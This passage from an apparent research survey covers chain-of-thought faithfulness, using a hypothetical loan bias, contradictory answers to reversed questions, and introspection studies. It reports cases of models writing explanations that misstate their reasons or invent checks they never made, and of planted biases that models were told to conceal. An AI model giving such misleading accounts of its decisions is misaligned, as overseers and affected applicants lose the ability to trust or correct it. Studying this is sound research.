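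Macar and colleagues used this design in their experiment with hints, but they kept every question on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 points. If the rate rose from 30 to 42 percent, for example, the hint may have been necessary for as few as 29 percent of the hinted answers. Even without the hint, the model might well have written the text they picked for such a question. Their results are more reliable evidence about individual texts when the model rarely gave the hinted answer without the hint.

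The same approach would work for loan applications, but running both versions of all 121 flipped pairs 100 times would take 24,200 responses, about eight times as many as the original test. It would separate the applications on which religion had a large effect from those on which the model was inconsistent. Some cases would remain unclear. If the model approved an application 60 percent of the time with one religion and 40 percent with the other, religion would have been necessary for somewhere between a third and all of the approvals with the first religion. The researchers could say that religion raised the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, but not that it decided a particular approval.

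Another option is to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, three of the four models they ran on their own machines gave the same answers every time at this setting, but a model they accessed over the internet still varied. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed only 39 percent of the disagreement in their main model. Results at a temperature of 0 also may not apply to a product that runs at a higher temperature.

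If both answers are stable, a flip shows that the change in wording altered the decision. Religion may still not be the cause, because the decision on a borderline application might flip after any small edit. Researchers can check this by also making edits that should not matter. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes an experiment that includes such edits, for example to an applicant's hobby. Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group, so that researchers don't mistake a model's response to one unusual name for a response to race. If the decision flips whenever the religion changes, however the sentence is worded, and stays the same after irrelevant edits, religion is very likely the cause.

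The published loan examples do not meet this standard, since each shows only one response per version. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the janitor's application when it described him as Caucasian, and ethnicity probably decided the answer to at least one of the two versions. Showing that it decided the rejection would require running both versions many more times.

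## When leaving a factor out misrepresents the decision

Suppose the model rejected a loan application that it would have approved if the sentence about religion had been different, but its written reasoning gives only financial grounds. Whether that reasoning misrepresents the decision depends on what it implies about everything it leaves out. The table shows four possibilities, using invented sentences from such a rejection.

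| Relation to the missing factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Silence | "The debt-to-income ratio of 45 percent weighs against approval." |
| Claim of limited scope | "I based this decision only on income, debts and credit history." |
| Explicit denial | "The applicant's religion played no part in this decision." |
| Shifting standard | "A ratio of 45 percent rules out approval", although the model accepted that ratio in the other version |

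### Which of these misrepresent

Because religion did play a part, the denial is false even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. A sentence such as "religion is irrelevant to creditworthiness" describes how lenders ought to decide, so it can be true even when religion swayed the outcome. Many readers would still take it to mean that the model had set religion aside. Arcuschin and colleagues would count either sentence as citing religion.

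The claim of limited scope is false too, even though it never mentions religion, because "only" rules out every factor the sentence omits. A weaker claim might be true. For example, a lender might approve applications that score at least 50 points. An applicant starts with 81, loses 30 for a high debt ratio and 2 for religion, and ends with 49. Removing either deduction would have led to approval, so both factors were decisive. The lender could fairly call the debt ratio the main problem, but not the only one.

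When the standard shifts, the words "rules out" misrepresent the decision, because the model approved the other version and so follows no such rule. "Weighs against" fits both decisions. A standard can also shift by chance. If the model sometimes approves and sometimes rejects the same file, "rules out" still exaggerates the importance of the ratio, but it hides an erratic decision rather than a religious bias.

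Leaving a factor out is the hardest case because it involves no false statement. Reasoning that presents the debt ratio as one consideration among several can be true even though it is incomplete, as defenders of such explanations rightly say. The omission misrepresents the decision when a reader can fairly infer that only the stated reasons mattered. That inference is stronger when those reasons look sufficient on their own, or when the reader asked for every factor that influenced the decision.

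In *Would this change your answer?*, a user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Picking two shows at random would have produced about the same number, so popularity probably contributed little, unless being last on the list counted against the show. The model's reasoning therefore left out the show's position, which affected the choice, and cited its popularity, which probably had little effect.

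### How an instruction changes what silence conveys

An employer can't tell whether race affected a decision just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, at least when the prompt is neutral. But when the prompt tells the model not to consider race, as the hiring prompts used by Karvonen and Marks do, the omission makes it look as though the model complied. The model may have left race out because of the instruction, but if race affected the decision, the employer is still mistaken in thinking it complied.

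An instruction to use a factor makes leaving it out less misleading. If a lender runs a programme for religious minorities and tells the model to take religion into account, nobody would read the model's silence about religion to mean that religion had no influence.

*Would this change your answer?* describes a user's request for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model instead wrote about the real Wilson, who sought peace. In 27 of the 30, it planned the timeline in its reasoning without mentioning how it would portray him, so someone who read the plan would have expected a dictator. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 of 30 responses, so the model had ignored the request because of what it knew about the real Wilson.

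### The counterfactual test

These judgments all apply the test Turpin described, that an explanation misrepresents a decision if it leads a careful reader to predict wrongly what the model would decide in another case. An explanation that only leaves the reader unsure does not fail this test. For example, "the debt ratio weighs against approval" gives little guidance about the next applicant. But "a ratio of 45 percent rules out approval" leads the reader to expect that the model would reject any applicant with that ratio, which may be wrong.

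Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should train models to behave consistently across related inputs, state the test formally. Let *p* be the prompt, *c* the chain of thought and *a* the answer. A tester changes the factors that *c* presents as decisive, which gives a new prompt *p*′, and the model produces a new answer *a*′. The score is

φ = 0 if *a* and *a*′ both match what *c* implies, and φ = −1 if they do not.

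Suppose the model writes that a debt ratio of 45 percent rules out approval. A tester then lowers the ratio to 20 percent and changes nothing else. If the model now approves the application, the explanation passes the test.

It would pass even if religion had also decided the original rejection, because the tester changed only what the explanation named. Finding the influence of religion requires a different edit, one that changes something the explanation left out and checks that the decision stays the same. Pres and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement, which they call invariance. If *q* is the request and *b* and *b*′ are two backgrounds that should not matter, the model's answers should satisfy

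P(answer | *b*, *q*) ≈ P(answer | *b*′, *q*).

An explanation can therefore be accurate about one applicant and misleading about the lender's policy. If an applicant's debts are so high that the model would reject her whatever her religion, "Her debts are too high" is true and omits nothing that mattered in her case. But a reader who concludes that the model treats everyone with the same finances alike will be wrong about some applicants closer to the borderline. Pres and colleagues describe a similar problem in models that adjust their answers to please users. Each response can look coherent, and the problem appears only when someone compares several.

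The test is worse at detecting small biases. In the previous section's calculation, changing the applicant's religion flipped about 121 of 1,490 decisions. A reader who didn't know about the bias and predicted the same decision for both versions would be right for 92 percent of the pairs. Telling that reader about the bias would barely help, because the best guess for almost any single application would still be no change. But the reader's errors would follow a pattern, since most of the flips favoured the minority religion. Scoring predictions one at a time gives little credit for disclosing such a bias and little penalty for omitting it, so an auditor interested in discrimination has to compare approval rates.

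### How often explanations mislead a reader

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the counterfactual test on 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees who quit, and whom a self-driving car should save. In most pairs, the two questions were real records that differed in one or two details. Five language models, acting as the readers, saw one question and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the other question, once with the tested model's explanation and once without.

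The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain would be 0.3, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points available. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, and the results were similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides.

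But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation seems reasonable by itself, but GPT-5.2 wasn't following the principle it cited. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question, so chance may explain some of these reversals, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

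They also examined which details were involved when explanations were misleading. In a task about predicting people's incomes from the 1994 US census, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education as when they did not. For sex, race and age, the ratio was about 1. The researchers conclude that explanations mislead mainly because complicated judgments are hard to describe, not because the model is trying to hide social bias. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a bias that changes only a few decisions in a hundred would hardly affect the ratio. Also, unlike a model that decides on loans, a model that estimates incomes in 1994 has good statistical reasons to discuss sex and race openly.

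Explanations were less helpful in *Would this change your answer?*, which concentrates on surprising behaviour and mistakes. The paper asked two models why they had behaved as they did and gave their replies to five predictor models. None of the predictors did better with the replies than with the original conversation alone. After further training, the two models gave more specific explanations, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones because the details were often wrong. A loan decision resembles the tasks that Mayne and colleagues used, since it rests on a short file of facts. But an unexpected bias in that decision is closer to the surprising behaviour, so an explanation is less likely to help.

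### Opposite questions with the same answer

A stricter version of the test uses two questions whose answers logically depend on each other. If a model answers No to "Is X bigger than Y?", it should answer Yes to "Is Y bigger than X?", unless the two are the same size. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models the two questions in each pair separately, without planting hints in the prompts.

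In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered No. In 200 runs of each question, it answered No to the first 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent. Either argument could be defended, but using a different one for each question let the model answer No to both.

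The researchers built 4,834 pairs of questions about 29 kinds of fact, such as the release dates of films and the locations of towns. They chose little-known subjects to make the questions harder, checked the facts against at least two sources, and used a language model to remove ambiguous pairs. Each model answered every question 10 times.

They flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

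- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards Yes or towards No by at least 5 points from an even split.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this lean.

The accuracy condition amounts to giving the same answer most of the time. Suppose that No is correct for one question and Yes for its reverse, and that a model answers No *n*₁ times out of 10 to the first and *n*₂ times out of 10 to the second. If all its other answers are Yes, its accuracies are *n*₁/10 and 1 − *n*₂/10, so

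difference in accuracy = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 10) / 10.

This reaches 50 points when at least 15 of the 20 answers are No.

The table gives rates for nine of the models, from the latest version of the paper. The numbers of pairs follow from the percentages.

| Model | Flagged pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 652 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 359 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 316 | 6.54% |
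| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 101 | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89 | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 22 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 2 | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Those trained to reason at length did best, but newer models were not always better. Of the two Claude Sonnet models without extended thinking, the newer did no better than the older. More reasoning did not always help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithfulness rose slightly when its limit was raised from 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) to 64,000. On some questions it had declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit, but invented reasons for a Yes or a No under the larger one.

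Some flagged pairs are probably due to chance. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would give 15 or more answers in the favoured direction for about 2 percent of pairs. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 percent of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

Ambiguous questions are another source of error. Stricter filtering reduced the range of rates from 3.2–19.6 percent in earlier versions of the paper to 0.04–13.5 percent, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the remaining pairs, or nearly 100, are still ambiguous. That can't explain the 652 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but it could explain all 18 for DeepSeek R1, so the lowest rates are hard to distinguish from zero.

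### Why a contradiction is stronger evidence

A shift of a few points in an average approval rate doesn't show that any particular decision is wrong. Each approval or rejection may be defensible, and any single flip may be due to chance. But when a model answers No to both of two opposite questions, at least one answer must be wrong. Repeating each question 10 times also shows that the model tends to contradict itself on that pair, so the evidence concerns particular questions and not just an average over thousands.

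The contradiction extends to the reasoning. If Gemini 2.5 Flash really decided what is south of what by comparing hemispheres, the same comparison would have settled the reversed question too. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues define a pair of responses as unfaithful when no single, stable rule could produce both, even if each chain of thought looks sensible by itself. Because this definition applies to the pair as a whole, it does not identify which of the two texts misstates the model's reasons.

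We also cannot tell from the contradiction alone what caused it. In the loan experiments, the researchers knew that the one sentence they changed concerned religion. Here the order of the two names changed, and the general lean towards Yes or No is only a likely explanation. The study found signs of that lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began, which suggests that the models decided early and then produced supporting arguments.

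Another explanation is that a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls. It might recall one release date for a film named first and another when the same film is named second, then reason faithfully from each. This fits about half of the flagged pairs in the typical model, where the facts changed between the two versions but the type of argument stayed the same. But in a median of 18 percent of flagged pairs, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, as in the example of the river and the salt flat. Differences in recall cannot explain those pairs. They could still be the kind of tilted reasoning Macar and colleagues describe, if the wording made one line of argument more likely.

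Loan decisions rarely produce such a clear contradiction. A model can logically approve one applicant and reject another, and Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithfulness is harder to detect when several arguments may be valid. The closest equivalent is two pieces of reasoning that apply incompatible standards, such as one that treats a debt ratio as disqualifying and another that accepts the same ratio. If a model did this consistently over many runs of both versions, the evidence against its stated standard would be nearly as strong as it is for the reversed questions.

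### Labelling explanations one at a time

Someone who receives a single explanation usually has no second version to compare it with, but occasionally the text alone gives grounds for doubt. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tried one example that failed, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every remaining case, though the text contains no such examination.

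Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tried to turn this kind of reading into a systematic test. They gave 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two experts in language-model reasoning then labelled each chain of thought as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. They first worked separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they could not resolve.

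Their instructions were to ignore whether the answer was right, so a text with errors could be faithful if it accurately showed flawed reasoning. The two main faults they looked for were reasoning that justifies an answer chosen in advance and reasoning whose steps do not really connect. They divided these faults into eight more specific signs. The most common were skipped steps (24 percent) and arguing mainly for the chosen option while neglecting the others (20 percent).

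| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts labelled 389 of 1,183 texts unfaithful, or 33 percent. The share was 23 percent for correct answers and 52 percent for wrong ones. The gap may be real, but the experts may also have found it hard to tell poor reasoning from unfaithful reasoning.

The two labelers' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But kappa was calculated after they had discussed their labels and unresolved cases had been removed, so it shows that two people could settle on a common reading, but not that they would have reached it independently.

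A more basic difficulty is that nobody observed the reasoning inside the models. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and use signs in the text as a substitute. Those signs can make faithful reasoning look unfaithful, and unfaithful reasoning look faithful. In one published example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It correctly answered that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and therefore did not stand for any phrase. The experts labelled this unfaithful because the model had supposedly overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, yet the steps follow from one another. A skipped step may also mean only that the step was easy for the model.

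The researchers also tested 11 automatic methods against these labels. The best was usually a language model that read the whole text and judged its faithfulness. Its F1 score, which combines how many unfaithful texts a method finds with how rarely it raises a false alarm, ranged from 42 to 79 out of 100. Methods that altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed generally did worse. But the labels also came from reading, so this result does not prove that reading is the better way to detect unfaithfulness. A method that measured real causal influence could score poorly wherever the experts had misjudged the text.

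For hidden biases, mistaking an unfaithful explanation for a faithful one matters more than the reverse. A rejection can discuss income, debts and credit history without skipped steps, reversals or irrelevant remarks. An expert who followed the instructions would probably label it faithful, even if the applicant's religion had decided the outcome.

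## Whether a model can be unaware of its biases

An auditor who finds no trace of a bias in a model's reasoning could ask the model about it directly. The answer is useful only if the model has some access to what influenced its decision. If it has no such access, it cannot report the bias, and we should not describe an explanation that omits the bias as concealing it.

"Aware" here describes what a model can do with information and implies nothing about consciousness. The word can mean at least four things.

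| Meaning of "aware" | What it would involve in the loan example |
|---|---|
| The model represents the feature internally | Its activations carry information about the applicant's religion |
| The feature is available to the written reasoning | The model can bring up religion while it assesses an application |
| The model can report the influence when asked | It correctly answers whether a different religion would have changed this decision |
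| The model knows its general tendency | It correctly predicts that it approves one religious group more often |

Models often meet the first two conditions. Karvonen and Marks found directions in models' activations that track race, and Grok often wrote about applicants' race. Neither result shows that a model can tell whether race changed its decision. To tell that, the model would need to know about its own processing as well as the applicant, because race's influence depends on what the model would have done with a different application.

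A model could also explain individual decisions correctly without knowing that its approval rates differ by religion, because no single case shows the difference. Even a record of its past decisions might not reveal the gap. If the approval rates were 50.0 and 46.3 percent, the model would need about 2,900 comparable applications from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level.

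### Information that a model holds but does not report

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a model's activations contain with what the model can report. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and altered its activations while it read one of them. They then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when they altered its activations, and trained a probe to answer the same question from the activations.

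Early in the model's training, the probe found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were no better than guessing, at 11.1 percent. By the end of basic training, the model reached 89.6 percent and the probe 99.1 percent. The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the model can use it in an answer.

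A model's behaviour and self-description can also change separately. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on risk questionnaires and two games in which players risk their winnings to earn more. It compared the effects of pushing the models' activations in various directions with the effects of pushing them in random ones.

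Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people or personality types clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed game choices in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. When the researchers combined the two kinds with opposite signs, reported and actual risk-taking moved opposite ways in 69 to 89 percent of the combinations. The researchers caused these mismatches, so the figures do not measure how often mismatches arise in normal use.

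*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) studied ordinary demographic associations by comparing models' internal representations with their answers to users who mentioned their gender, race or other characteristics. It concluded that tests of behaviour underestimate the associations inside the models. A model may therefore represent an association that appears neither in its answers nor in its explanations of them.

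### Preferences that researchers trained into models

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) models on examples of behaviours such as making risk-seeking choices. The models could then describe the new tendency, although the examples never named it and the prompts gave no clue to it. This suggests that a model can be aware of a general tendency without reviewing its past decisions. But the training may have changed the model's behaviour and its self-description together, without giving it any way to inspect the behaviour. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) follows up on the study by Betley and colleagues.

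Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more detailed reports. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. The character preferred the option with the higher total

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the option's score on that attribute. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and asked the model to report them in a separate conversation, so it could not work them out from its own answers.

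They also trained the models to report weights accurately, using some of the characters as examples. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Weights and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
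| Untrained weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The ability therefore extended to weights that the models had without training, which the researchers measured with 100 new characters and new types of choice. This result is harder to interpret because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. For example, a model may predict that most people prefer a cheaper cereal. Common sense could not reveal the random weights, and the original models' reports had almost no relation to them. The experiment did not check whether another model could have predicted the untrained weights equally well. Practice may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for instance by giving price a negative number.

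Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Their study looked at preferences about products and services, so it does not show that a model can report a racial or religious bias.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B at different points in its training (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026). At an early point, the model's choices correlated well with the random weights (0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report. The early result is good evidence that a model can act on a preference without being able to report it.

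Whether the model could report its preference seemed to depend on where it stored that preference. The version that could report it stored it in earlier layers, where perhaps the layers that produce self-descriptions could use it. Training only the first 10 to 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers made its reports more accurate. A bias picked up in ordinary training might be stored in earlier or later layers, so results with one preference may not hold for another.

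### Reports about hints and injected concepts

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to those on chains of thought. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint. The answer changed in about half of the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent. A model that nearly always denies being influenced will be right in nearly every case where the hint had no effect, so its correct denials are not evidence of self-knowledge.

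The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on examples of how hints had affected the original. The copy got the effect exactly right in 83.4 percent of new cases, compared with 58.1 percent for a Llama model trained to describe Qwen3-8B. This suggests that sharing the original's internals helped. But the copy was describing the original model's behaviour, and the training may have changed the copy's own.

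In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues had also found that trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model might do this by working out its answer internally and then describing that answer. It would not need to know why it gave the answer.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. A model's self-report must be accurate, must depend on the internal state it describes, and must not be inferred from the model's earlier output. The model must also have recognised the state internally before reporting it, though the study has only indirect evidence for this condition. A model that reread its loan assessment and inferred a bias from the unusually harsh tone would therefore not count as introspecting.

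Lindsey tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability unreliable and makes no claim about subjective experience.

Training can also suppress such reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study of injected concepts in open models, examined a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that is associated with refusing requests. Removing this direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model could evidently detect many more injections than it normally reported.

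Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar division within three other models. One group of components affected whether a model reported any change, and another helped determine where it located the change. Resetting the first group could stop a model from reporting a change even when the second group still supplied the location.

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the hints or disturbances. The results show that models can sometimes report an internal influence, and that they can fail to mention one for several reasons. But an injected concept is much stronger and more unusual than a slight preference for one group of applicants.

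### Ordinary knowledge and ordinary biases

Evidence of introspection is weaker for what models learn in normal training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. If a model can introspect, its replies should predict its own probabilities better than they predict a nearly identical model's. They found no such advantage.

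Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured nine kinds of behaviour in 12 model configurations, some of which were the same model with and without reasoning. One behaviour was demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions on topics such as loans, jobs and parole. For each topic and group, they measured how much more or less often a model decided in favour of applicants from that group than in favour of a 40-year-old white man. They then asked the models to predict these gaps.

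The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured results. A high correlation means the predictions correctly separated situations with larger effects from those with smaller effects.

| Source of the prediction | Demographic bias | Average over all nine behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.15 | 0.16 |
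| The model, about itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the test questions | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the test questions | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The models' descriptions of their own bias were no better than guesses. They did better when they saw the questions, but they did just as well when asked about AI agents in general, and other models' descriptions of themselves matched a model's bias at least as well as its own description did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly draw on general knowledge of AI assistants. Demographic bias was among the behaviours that differed most between the models, so shared biases do not explain these results.

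The measurements were noisy, so the researchers excluded five of the 12 configurations from the results on demographic bias. There was a slight sign that models know something about their own biases in particular. When models had seen the questions, their predictions about themselves added a little to what could be predicted from other models' measured biases, with a partial correlation of 0.15. But a model could produce that result by reading the questions well, without knowing anything about itself.

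The researchers suggest that a model has no internal record of how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. When it processes a text, its activations represent that text and the response to it, whereas the rate is a pattern in what the model would do across many texts. Further training can teach a model facts about its rates, but the gains did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models may afterwards describe what they used to do.

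### What people know about their own implicit attitudes

Psychologists have a similar dispute about implicit attitudes, which are people's automatic reactions to social groups. They often measure these attitudes with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which compares how quickly people sort words and pictures when a group shares a response key with pleasant words and when it shares one with unpleasant words. Many psychologists have regarded implicit attitudes as unconscious, partly because IAT scores often differ from the views people express on questionnaires.

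In 2014, Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five of these tests before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, with a median correlation of 0.65 between a person's predictions and scores. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 exact replications and found an average correlation of 0.56, with higher correlations in laboratories than online.

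These correlations measure whether people can predict the pattern of their scores across groups, not whether they can predict how large the scores are. Goedderz (2023) notes that the same participants systematically underestimated and mislabelled their results. People can therefore know which of their biases are stronger without knowing how strong any of them is.

People might also guess the pattern of their scores from what they know about their society, as a model might guess from what it knows about AI assistants. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, checked this with five tests of gender stereotypes. People's predictions of their own scores were more accurate than predictions by randomly chosen others, which suggests some self-knowledge. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* showed no comparable advantage.

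Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris object that people can infer their attitudes toward familiar groups from a lifetime of experience with them. In experiments with 4,448 participants, they created new attitudes and pushed the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. Participants' predictions of their implicit attitudes were either unrelated to their actual results or accurate only for those whose two attitudes happened to agree. The researchers conclude that people mostly infer their implicit attitudes rather than observe them directly.

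People predicted familiar biases fairly well and planted ones poorly, while models have so far reported planted preferences better than ordinary social biases. One possible reason is that people remember how they have reacted to other people. A model that handles each application in a separate conversation has no such memories, though training may teach it something about its tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar found that giving models their own measured results from other topics did not improve the models' predictions of demographic bias.

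### Unfaithful but not dishonest

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an explanation can be unfaithful without any intent to deceive. Dishonesty requires that the model had access to information that contradicted its explanation and gave the explanation anyway in order to mislead. If an applicant's religion decided the outcome but the model had no access to that influence, its explanation was not dishonest. To have that access, the model must represent the religion's effect on the decision in some way, not just the religion itself.

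Whether a model is being dishonest also depends on what it claims. A model might know that it generally favours one religion but be unable to tell whether this affected a particular applicant. Giving only financial reasons that it had no grounds to doubt would then not be lying, but claiming, in order to mislead, that it treats all religions alike would be. If the model did not know about the general bias either, confidently denying bias would still be a fault, because the accurate answer would be that it could not tell.

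More honest reporting could fix a model that conceals a bias, but it would not help one that is unaware of the bias. That model would need better access to its own processing, or its developers would have to measure the bias from outside.

### How to tell unawareness from concealment

Direct questions need a control. An auditor could run many applications repeatedly to find some where religion greatly changes the chance of approval and others where it makes almost no difference. The auditor would then ask the model about both kinds and calculate

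P(reports influence | religion mattered) − P(reports influence | religion did not matter).

If a model reports an influence clearly more often when it is present than when it is absent, its reports track the influence. The trials without the influence are essential to this comparison. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a version of Gemma that had received only basic training. It reported an injected thought in about 40 percent of the trials with one and in 42 percent of the trials without one, so its reports did not indicate whether a thought had been injected.

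A result near zero could mean that the model was unaware or that it denied every influence. The auditor could then make it easier for the model to admit an influence, for instance by asking how an AI agent in general would have decided. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, so some denials depend on whom the question is about. They also asked small models how many items on a list of behaviours they would engage in, so the models didn't have to admit to any particular one. This method revealed no hidden self-knowledge in four of the evaluations, but they did not try it on demographic bias.

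Asking the model to predict its own approval rates would test whether it knows its general tendency. This test needs the same comparisons with other models and with AI agents in general, because a model could correctly predict that it favors minority applicants just by knowing that similar models do. If it accurately predicted the gap in approval rates for other models but denied its own, that would suggest it was reluctant to admit the bias, though it might assume that it was an exception.

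An internal probe could help explain a denial if it detected whether religion had influenced the decision. Merely finding religion in the activations would prove little, because the application states it. Even detecting an influence would not prove concealment, since the OLMo results show that a probe can find information the model cannot report. Evidence of concealment would be stronger if removing the model's tendency to deny or refuse made its answers accurate without producing many false admissions. That still would not establish an intention to deceive, because training can make denial a habit.

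Atkinson and colleagues offer another internal test, which measures how far a model's choices and its reports about them rely on the same parts of the network. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so a low similarity in one model would not show that it was unaware of its biases.

Auditors could first try these methods on cases where they already know whether the model is hiding a preference or is unable to report it. Arcuschin and colleagues' planted biases are cases of hiding, because the prompt stated the preference and told the model to conceal it. The early version of Qwen3-32B followed a preference that it could not report. If a method could tell these two cases apart, it would be reasonable to try it on an ordinary bias in lending.

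## What realistic tasks change about laboratory articulation rates

If a model mentions a hint in 25 percent of the answers the hint influenced, published results give little reason to expect it to mention an applicant's religion about as often when religion decides a loan. Rates for a single model vary greatly between laboratory experiments. Studies of hiring and lending also test different kinds of features, calculate rates over different sets of answers, and use different rules for what counts as a mention.

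### Laboratory rates for one model

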